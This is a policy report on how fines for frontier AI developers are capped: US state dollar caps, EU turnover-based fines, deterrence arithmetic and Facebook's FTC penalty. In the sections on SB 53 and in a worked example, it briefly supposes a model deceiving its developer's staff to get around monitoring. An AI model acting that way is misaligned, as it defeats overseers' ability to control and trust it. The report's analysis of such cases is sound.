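# Fixed penalty caps and turnover-based fines for frontier AI companies

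## How fines are capped and what deterrence requires

Governments that regulate frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, cap their fines at either a fixed sum or a share of a company's turnover, meaning its annual revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 law on safety disclosures, sets a fixed cap on civil penalties of $1 million per violation, which is the same for every company under the law. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, uses a turnover-based fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks. Under both laws, the fine imposed can be lower than the cap.

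Which ceiling is higher depends on the company's turnover and the number of violations. For a company with $500 million in turnover, a 3% cap is $15 million, which equals the maximum for fifteen violations at $1 million each. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, it would take 300 violations to reach the 3% cap. In general, if c is the cap per violation, r the percentage and T the turnover, the fixed cap allows the larger total fine once the number of violations exceeds rT/c. For a large company, the fixed cap therefore allows a smaller total fine unless its conduct counts as a great many violations.

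### The parts of a penalty rule

The laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main penalties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the arithmetic steps in training). A fast-growing company can cross the revenue threshold in a year. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

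The matching concept in EU law is the undertaking, meaning the whole economic unit, which is often a corporate group and not just the subsidiary that broke the rule. If a subsidiary with €100 million in turnover belongs to a group with €100 billion, a 3% cap is €3 million when based on the subsidiary's turnover and €3 billion when based on the group's.

How violations are counted matters most under a fixed cap. If a developer files a required incident report thirty days late, a court might count one violation, with a ceiling of $1 million, or thirty daily violations, with a ceiling of $30 million. If the law let the court count each affected user as a separate violation, the total could reach billions of dollars. Turnover-based ceilings depend less on counting because they normally apply to the infringement as a whole, though an authority that finds several separate infringements may be able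 to fine each of them.

The authority or court sets the amount of each fine, up to the cap. In California, the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. Neither law requires a fine near the maximum, so the cap is a poor predictor of the actual amount.

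The two systems also differ in who imposes the penalty and who hears the appeal. In California the attorney general has to sue, a judge sets the penalty, and the company can appeal to a higher court. Many American cases settle before a judgment, and the ceiling then matters mainly as a threat in the bargaining. In the EU the authority issues the fine itself. For general-purpose models that authority is the Commission, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase its fines. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, national authorities impose fines and national courts review them. The imposed fine is the sum an authority orders. The collected fine is the sum that has reached the treasury after appeals, which can take years. Apart from legal fees and interest, the company pays only the collected fine.

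### Turnover, run rate, profit and valuation

Turnover is the revenue a company booked in a completed financial year. Both the AI Act and the GDPR use the preceding financial year, so a fine decided in December 2026 would be based on 2025 revenue. This lag hardly matters for most companies, but it matters a great deal for Anthropic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. Those nine months total about seven times the turnover of 2025, and any percentage ceiling will rise by at least that factor once fines are based on 2026 revenue.

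AI companies usually advertise their run rate instead. This is an informal measure that extends the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a day to twelve months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

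Even an accurate run rate can be far from turnover. OpenAI booked $13.07 billion in 2025, but its monthly revenue was near $2 billion by the end of that year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). That monthly figure is equivalent to $24 billion a year. Run rates are also hard to check. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion at the end of September 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later put annualized revenue at that date close to $50 billion. Actual revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which is $40 billion annualized. Friar's figure is consistent with that quarter, since a growing company ends a quarter selling faster than its average, but the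 $70 billion figure is much harder to reconcile with it.

Turnover depends partly on accounting choices, even when it is audited. When a customer buys an AI model through a cloud provider, the developer may record the whole price as revenue (gross) or only what remains after the provider's share (net). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that Anthropic's gross accounting inflates its headline revenue relative to companies that report net. Two developers with identical sales could therefore face different caps on turnover-based fines.

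Profit would be a poor base for fining these companies, since a fine set as a share of OpenAI's 2025 profit would have been zero. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, reported a loss of about $38.5 billion for that year from leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. TechSpot put the operating loss, which leaves out financing and similar items, at $20.92 billion.

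Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar instruments that investors can turn into shares. The charge grew because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss for the same six months was only $693 million. A company that reports a loss may also still have the money to pay a fine. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 included $1.5 billion for settling Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors. The settlement equaled about a third of that year's revenue, and the company kept growing.

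Valuation, finally, is what investors think the whole company is worth. It reflects the profits they expect over many years, and it can change quickly. In October 2026 some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including employee options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. By 3 December the shares were 45% above that price, which implies a valuation of roughly $2.2 trillion, counted the same way.

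The table compares the two AI developers with Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta, the parent of Facebook. The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their annual reports for 2025 and their share prices at the end of that year.

| Company | Revenue, 2025 (audited) | Net profit or loss, 2025 (audited) | Latest run rate (unaudited) | Valuation or market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion, from leaked accounts (TechSpot) | Loss of about $38.5 billion (Zitron) | $50 billion, end of November 2026 (Hindustan Times) | $1.25 trillion, latest private financing (Hindustan Times) |
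| Anthropic | $4.585 billion (Financial Express) | Loss of $41.97 billion (Financial Express) | $47 billion, late May 2026 (Futurum Group); third-quarter revenue times four gives about $67 billion | About $2.2 trillion, 3 December 2026 (calculated from the share price) |
| Alphabet | $402.8 billion | Profit of $132.2 billion | None used | About $3.8 trillion, end of 2025 |
| Meta | $201.0 billion | Profit of $60.5 billion | None used | About $1.7 trillion, end of 2025 |

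Anthropic's 2025 figures count as audited because US securities rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus of this kind. Alphabet's market value has probably fallen since the date in the table. In November 2026, Gulf News listed Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia as the three largest companies in the S&P 500, with Nvidia third at $3.6 trillion.

Turnover-based fines scale with an AI company's revenue, but they scale poorly with what investors expect the company to become. Investors value OpenAI at about 96 times its 2025 revenue and Alphabet at about nine times, so a fine of 1% of turnover would cost OpenAI about 0.01% of its market value and Alphabet about 0.1%.

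### Becker's condition

The standard starting point in economics for judging whether any of these sums is large enough to change behaviour is Gary Becker's 1968 article "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach". The article treats an offender as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. If the offence brings income Y, the chance of punishment is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, then the offender's expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a firm that cares only about how much money it makes on average, this reduces to Y − pf.

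The condition for deterrence follows directly. A fine deters a profit-seeking firm when the probability of being fined times the fine exceeds the gain from the breach:

p × F > G

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping legally required safety work and estimates a 10% chance of being fined. To deter the breach, the fine has to exceed $50 million / 0.10, or $500 million. With a $400 million fine, the expected penalty is $40 million, so the developer still gains $10 million on average from the breach. Raising the chance of a fine to 20% would reduce the fine needed to $250 million.

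Becker noticed that probability and severity can substitute for each other, and that severity is often the cheaper of the two. Investigators cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state. This is an argument for high ceilings, because an authority with few staff can make up for a low p only if the law lets it impose a large F. (Becker's own target was not zero offences. He wanted penalties that minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of enforcement, so the harm to others matters in his analysis as well as the offender's gain.)

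The F in the condition is the fine the company expects to pay, which differs from the ceiling for several reasons, including delay. If appeals postpone payment by five years and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the $500 million fine has to grow to about $805 million to deter as much, unless interest makes up the difference. Disgorgement, a court order to give up profits made by unlawful conduct, reduces the fine needed. If a company that gets caught must surrender the $50 million as well as pay the penalty, the penalty needs to exceed only $450 million.

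Both ceilings can fall short of the $500 million fine needed in the example. At $1 million per violation, a 10% chance of a fine deters only a violation worth less than $100,000, and deterring the $50 million breach would require fines for more than 500 violations. At 3% of turnover, a $500 million fine requires turnover of $16.7 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic booked that much in 2025, though Anthropic had passed it by the end of September 2026 and OpenAI very likely had too.

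G is the hardest term to estimate. A company that skips a test saves the cost of the test, which may be small. It may also release a model some weeks before a rival, and investors would factor that lead into its valuation long before it appeared in turnover. If a breach raised OpenAI's value by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain $1.25 billion. With a 10% chance of a fine, deterrence would then require a fine of more than $12.5 billion, nearly all the revenue OpenAI booked in 2025.

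## The dollar caps in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws on frontier AI cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million per violation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a heavily amended version in March 2026. Illinois enacted the third, SB 315, in July 2026. All three mainly require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

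### The penalty clauses

California's clause is only two sentences long. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation", if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a document that the law requires, in the form the law requires;
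- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own safety framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

The safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, is a public document in which the company describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and limits them. The law lists topics for the framework but leaves the substance to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The penalty for breaking the framework therefore turns a company's own promises into legal duties, and a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law. For example, if a framework promises an outside test of every new model,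 each release without one is a possible violation, but a company that promises only "appropriate testing" may never clearly violate its framework. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The company must also produce a transparency report for each new model. Normally every three months, it must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments for models that it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

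Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even without harm if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Few events will meet these definitions, so failing to report an event will rarely be a violation.

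The clause has two other limits. The ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a startup could train a frontier model with investors' money and stay outside the penalty clause until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. If the law had been in force in 2025, the clause would not have covered Anthropic, because its 2024 revenue was below the threshold.

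New York's clause covers the same four failures in nearly the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill that became law in March 2026, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again depending on severity. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, so a developer that reports on the tenth day would violate New York's law even though it had complied with California's.

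New York also has a small daily penalty, which California lacks. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. After notice and a hearing, the office can levy $1,000 for each day the company operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement or fails to correct false information it submitted. A full year would cost $365,000. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the office's running costs.

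The daily penalty comes "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the act. A company that fails to submit a disclosure statement has arguably also failed to transmit a required document. If so, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million on top of the daily penalty, or $3 million if the company had broken the law before.

Illinois uses the same two amounts, up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Their examples of penalised failures are missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, and not having an outside auditor check compliance each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement. The engrossed version of the Illinois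 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted text, also bans false statements and requires developers to comply with their frameworks. The penalty may cover those failures too, since Levi and colleagues do not present their list as complete.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws start a year later, but Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until 2028.

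| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Ceiling, each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Daily penalty | None in the penalty clause | $1,000 for a missing or false disclosure statement | None reported |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
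| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York's act expressly bars private lawsuits based on its provisions but leaves remedies under other laws intact. For example, someone injured by an AI model could still sue the developer for negligence, and the caps would not limit those damages.

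The attorney general first has to find out about the violation, and the laws differ in how likely that is. In California and New York, incident reports go to a different office, which may not know when a company has failed to file one. An employee might know, and California's law protects employees responsible for handling these risks if they report violations. Cooley notes that New York's amended act dropped its employee protections. In Illinois, the auditor could help uncover violations from 2028. The engrossed bill requires the auditor's report to describe any material deviations from the framework and disclosure rules. The developer would have to send the attorney general a redacted copy, which would come close to a yearly list of possible violations.

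### What counts as one violation

Neither California's penalty clause nor New York's act defines "violation". A court could therefore count a missed incident report, as in the earlier example, as one violation or as one for each day of delay. False statements are harder to count. Suppose a developer falsely claims in a transparency report that it assessed a model for catastrophic risk. It repeats the claim in a second report and in a blog post, and all three stay online for a year. A court could count one violation for the single false claim, three for the three times the developer made it, 365 for the days it stayed online, or one for each person who read it.

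The wording favours counting few violations. The penalty applies when a developer "makes a statement" or "fails to report an incident". A developer that repeats a false claim in a new document makes another statement, but one that leaves an old document online probably does not. Reporting an incident a month late is still a single failure to report.

New York's act contains stronger evidence against counting by the day. The legislature wrote "for each day" into the $1,000 penalty, which expressly covers failure to correct false information, but not into the million-dollar clause. Courts usually treat such a difference within one statute as deliberate. California's clause has no such contrast, but other California laws explicitly set daily penalties. Proposition 65, the state's law on warnings about toxic chemicals, sets a penalty per day for each violation.

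The argument for counting many violations draws on California's consumer protection laws, which allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and also leave "violation" undefined. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the misrepresentations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications.

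A court seems unlikely to apply this method to SB 53. At $1 million each, 240,000 violations would raise the maximum penalty to $240 billion, possibly for one false paragraph on a popular website. Both the US and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines. Judges can multiply a small penalty many times and still reach a reasonable total, but a $1 million cap gives them good reason to count violations narrowly. The higher cap per violation could therefore lead to a smaller total than a low cap would.

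New York and Illinois set a higher cap for "subsequent" violations, which could mean any violation after the first, or only one that happened after a court had already penalised the company. New York's text does not settle which reading applies. If the New York attorney general sues over ten failures at once, the first reading gives a ceiling of $1 million plus nine times $3 million, or $28 million. The second gives $10 million, because no court had penalised the company when the failures occurred.

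A single lapse can also fall under several parts of the clause. If a company skips a test it committed to in its framework, it has failed to comply with the framework. If it then describes the test as done in its transparency report, it has made a false statement, and the report may also be deficient. An attorney general could plead three violations, and a defence lawyer could argue there was only one.

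The act lets New York's new office adopt rules to implement the law, which could reduce the uncertainty. Otherwise, courts will resolve it in the first contested cases. California's courts may resolve it first, because OpenAI has already faced allegations that it broke SB 53.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 2028, when all three laws apply in full, a large frontier developer discovers that one of its models deceived staff to get around monitoring, in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The company does not report it. The company has also promised in its framework to get an outside evaluation before every release, but it releases two models without one. It then claims in both transparency reports and in its annual framework update that the evaluations took place. This goes on for 100 days before the attorneys general find out.

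The company missed one report, made three false statements and released two models in breach of its framework. That makes three violations if each kind of failure counts once, six if each act counts separately, and 300 if each kind of failure counts once a day. The New York column below assumes that "subsequent" means later in time.

| Method of counting | Violations | Ceiling in California | Ceiling in New York |
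|---|---|---|---|
| One per kind of failure | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| One per separate act | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |
| One per kind of failure per day | 300 | $300 million | $898 million |

If Illinois penalises all three kinds of failure, its ceilings match New York's. The company owes each state its own reports and documents, so all three could bring cases over the same events. The combined ceiling would then be $17 million, $38 million or about $2.1 billion.

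The middle method fits the wording best. It gives a maximum of $38 million, about what OpenAI took in every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. Reaching that maximum would require three successful lawsuits, with the judge in each choosing the highest penalty for every violation.

Under the two lower counts, the maximum penalty does not rise if a company waits another 90 days after missing the deadline for the incident report. The judge may treat a longer silence as more severe, but only within the same cap. A company that has missed the deadline and thinks nobody else knows about the incident therefore has little financial reason to report it.

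### How the ceilings fell

Legislators in California and New York began with penalties that grew with the size of the developer. California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30%. Both the California Assembly committee's analysis and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* give these percentages. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the cap for a first violation would always have exceeded $10 million.

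According to the committee's analysis, these penalties applied when a model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53 has a far lower ceiling, but it also penalises paperwork failures that harm no one, so comparing the amounts alone somewhat exaggerates how much the penalties were weakened. However, the maximum under SB 53's clause is still $1 million per violation even if a company breaks its framework and people die as a result.

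Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the size of the penalties in the passages of his veto message quoted in the committee's analysis, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable."

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which at first had a maximum penalty of $10 million and several tiers that depended on the violation. By the committee's hearing on 11 September, amendments had reduced the maximum to $1 million and replaced the tiers with one clause. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The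 last two changes could also reduce what a company pays, because violations are harder to find without audits and fewer reportable incidents mean fewer possible violations.

New York's ceiling fell in two steps. The original Assembly bill, introduced on 5 March 2025 (BillTrack50, *NY A06453*, 2025), allowed penalties of up to 5% of training costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. These percentages were half of those in SB 1047, but they applied to the total computing cost of all the developer's frontier models, while SB 1047 counted only the model in question. For a company that had trained five equally expensive models, 5% of the total would be 25% of the cost of one.

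A cap based on training costs is particularly useful for regulating AI companies because it rises when they spend money on a model, which can be years before the model earns much revenue. Its weakness is that the company largely determines the cost figure. The New York draft valued computing at average cloud prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", so a developer with its own data centres would have had some room to choose a low estimate.

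The draft also addressed companies that might put their models in a subsidiary with few assets. A court could hold affiliated companies jointly responsible for a penalty if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery of the penalty. The later versions omit this provision. Under the current act, affiliates' revenue counts in determining whether a company is a large frontier developer, but the penalty clause does not make the affiliates pay.

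The legislature passed fixed amounts instead. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set the ceilings at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the training cost at which a model came under SB 1047, though the drafters may not have had that in mind. The change made no difference for the cheapest covered models, but the ceiling no longer rose with the cost of the model.

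Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, and the March 2026 amendment cut both amounts by 90%. It also removed the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the unlawful conduct. California's cap was still $1 million per violation after New York's amendment, according to Cooley's comparison of the laws.

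The next table shows the ceilings for a developer that has spent $1 billion on computing to train a single frontier model.

| Bill or law | Rule | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | 10%, then 30% of training cost | $100 million | $300 million |
| SB 53, earlier version (2025) | Tiers up to a fixed maximum | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53, enacted (2025) | Fixed cap | $1 million | $1 million |
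| RAISE Act, first draft (2025) | 5%, then 15% of training cost | $50 million | $150 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed (2025) | Fixed caps | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Fixed caps | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 315, enacted (2026) | Fixed caps | $1 million | $3 million |

For this developer, New York's maximum penalty is 1/50 of what the first draft allowed. California's is 1/100 of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation and 1/300 of what it would have allowed for a later one.

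### Who wanted lower penalties

In California, the pressure to lower the penalty came from business groups. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill's authors had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, and listed the lower penalty among the changes. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby, objected even to the reduced penalty in a joint letter. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and warned that it would punish good-faith developers for technical mistakes. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for enforcement only against material failures.

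The letter has a point about corrections, since the clause provides no grace period and covers even minor deficiencies in a document. But the letter treats the maximum as the standard fine. The amount must depend on severity and has no minimum, so a court could set a token penalty for a formatting mistake. An attorney general would have little reason to spend months suing over such a mistake.

The committee thought SB 53 had "a much more lenient enforcement mechanism and penalty" than SB 1047. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued in its letter that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, whereas SB 53 would hold every large developer to the same rules. It mentioned monetary penalties among the bill's features but did not discuss their size. The argument depends on that size,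 because the incentive Anthropic described remains if cutting back on safety gains a company more than the expected penalty costs it.

In New York, Governor Hochul "pressed substantially downward" on the penalties in her negotiations with legislators, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting stakes "modest". The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also describes "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". It lists the $3 million fine for repeat violations among the law's improvements on California's, but does not compare it to the $30 million that the legislature had passed.

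The main reason lawyers give for the New York amendment is consistency between the states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes it as bringing the law closer to California's, which may ease compliance for companies that operate in both. Consistency is a good reason to use the same definitions and kinds of documents, but a weak reason to lower the fines, because a company that follows the rules has the same work to do whether the penalty is $1 million or $10 million. The two laws also still differ in ways that create extra work, such as the deadline for incident reports and the disclosure statement.

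The amounts seem to have caused little conflict by the time Illinois acted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators and no House members voted against it. The low penalties may not be why the companies supported the bill, since they had to prepare for similar rules in California and New York anyway, and the audit requirement is a real burden. Still, they accepted a stricter duty than either of the other states imposes, with a penalty no higher than New York's.

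### A federal penalty by the day

Congress could override all of these caps. Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. A federal bill could also set a much higher ceiling. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would reportedly allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

At $250,000 a day, the maximum penalty for a single violation would pass California's $1 million cap after four days and New York's $3 million cap for repeat violations after twelve. A violation lasting a full year could bring a penalty of up to $91.25 million. The daily rate is 250 times what New York charges for a missing disclosure statement. In the worked example, the maximum for six violations lasting 100 days each would be $150 million, about four times the combined $38 million under the three state laws.

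A daily penalty also gives a developer that has missed a reporting deadline a reason to report late rather than never, because each further day without a report could raise its penalty by as much as $250,000. The effect on false statements is less clear. If the violation is the act of making the statement, it may last only a day, and the maximum penalty is then $250,000, a quarter of California's. If the violation continues until the company corrects the statement, the maximum for a false claim that stays online for a year is $91.25 million.

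## Facebook's billion-dollar penalties under per-violation laws

In July 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty under a law that allowed at most $42,530 per violation. Five years later it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in a case under a law that allowed at most $25,000 per violation. Both caps are far below the $1 million cap in the state AI laws, but the totals were large because the authorities could count violations in the millions.

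### The 2012 order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives consumers, but it generally cannot seek a penalty for a first deception. The Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (2019) explains that the agency can seek penalties once a company violates an existing FTC order. Facebook therefore paid no money in its first settlement with the agency. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. The resulting order, final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their data or how much of it other companies could see. It also required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years.

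In March 2018 news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated and concluded that Facebook had kept doing much of what the order prohibited. According to the FTC (2019), apps could still collect data about the friends of people who installed them, even if those friends had chosen stricter privacy settings. Facebook had removed a warning about this from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. In 2014 the company announced it would end this access, but some developers allegedly kept it until June 2018.

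The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, and Facebook did not admit wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020) reports that a federal judge approved it in April 2020 but wrote that the allegations raised doubts about whether US privacy laws were adequate. There was no appeal, and Facebook paid the full fine soon afterwards.

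### From $42,530 to $5 billion

The FTC Act treats each violation of an order as a separate offence, and each day of a continuing failure to obey also counts as one. The government could therefore have counted Facebook's violations in several ways, with very different maximum penalties.

| Method of counting | Violations | Ceiling at $42,530 each |
|---|---|---|
| One per count in the complaint that alleged a breach of the order | 5 | $213,000 |
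| One per day, for a single failure from December 2012 to June 2018 | About 2,000 | $85 million |
| One per user misled about facial recognition | About 60 million | $2.6 trillion |
| One per view of a deceptive page | About 900 million | $38 trillion |

The government used the last method in the *Plaintiff’s Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019), in which it asked the court to approve the settlement. It counted each view of a Facebook page containing an allegedly deceptive privacy statement as one violation. Daily counting would have produced far less than $5 billion, even if all five counts had lasted the full five and a half years.

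The $38 trillion ceiling exceeds the annual output of the US economy, so it was no guide to what Facebook should pay. The two sides negotiated the actual amount over several months. The FTC based the range it sought on the 900 million views, and the final sum was about 0.013% of the maximum, or $5.56 per view. That odd per-view figure suggests that the two sides agreed on a round total and divided it afterwards.

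To show that $5.56 per violation was reasonable, the United States cited two cases that had gone to court. Reader's Digest, a magazine publisher, had paid $1.75 million for about 18 million violations of an FTC order, or 10 cents each. In 2017 a judge ordered Dish Network, a satellite television company, to pay $168 million for 66 million violations of telemarketing rules, or $2.54 each. In all three cases, the number of violations was enormous and the penalty for each was very small.

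Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, later wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga* (2022) that a senior FTC official had "largely admitted" to a trade in which the commissioners gave up seeking testimony and documents from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in exchange for a higher fine. Chopra was not a neutral witness, but the majority also acknowledged that agencies bargain with releases from legal claims. If Facebook did pay for better terms for its executives, the penalty for deceiving users was less than the full $5 billion.

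### The majority and the dissenters

In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, the three commissioners in the majority compared the settlement with what they could have won at trial (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019). They put the penalty at about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and 23% of its profit, and thought it highly unlikely that a judge would have imposed anything close to that. The highest civil penalty a court had awarded in an FTC consumer protection case was the Dish judgment, at 12% of Dish's profits, although the theoretical maximum was over $727 billion. The commissioners could find federal civil penalties in the billions only in cases of environmental disaster or large financial fraud, such as the $5.5 billion that BP agreed to pay over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

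Later events in the Dish case support their caution. In 2020 an appeals court upheld most of the findings against the company but sent the penalty back to the trial judge to recalculate, because she had started from Dish's profits instead of the harm. Dish then settled, and the federal government's share fell to $126 million. A penalty of 23% of Facebook's profit would have been hard to defend before that court.

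The settlement was also probably larger than a turnover-based fine could have been. The GDPR's highest ceiling is 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Facebook in 2018 was $2.2 billion. *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* (2019) notes that the penalty was more than twice what an EU regulator could impose. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) disputes the comparison because the complaint alleged many violations over many years, for which the GDPR could have exposed Facebook to far greater fines, bans on processing data and private claims for damages. Larger fines are possible in principle, but Meta's largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023, is much smaller than the FTC penalty.

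Chopra's main objection concerned Facebook's gains from violating the order, which the majority had not estimated. He thought a rigorous estimate would be well above $5 billion. Misleading settings kept more data flowing to app developers, which made Facebook more attractive to them and drew in more users and advertisers. Even if the gains had been exactly $5 billion, the $5 billion penalty would only have cancelled them out. In 2012 the FTC had obtained $22.5 million from Google for violating an order, over five times Google's estimated gain of roughly $4 million. The same multiple of a $5 billion gain would have been a penalty of more than $25 billion.

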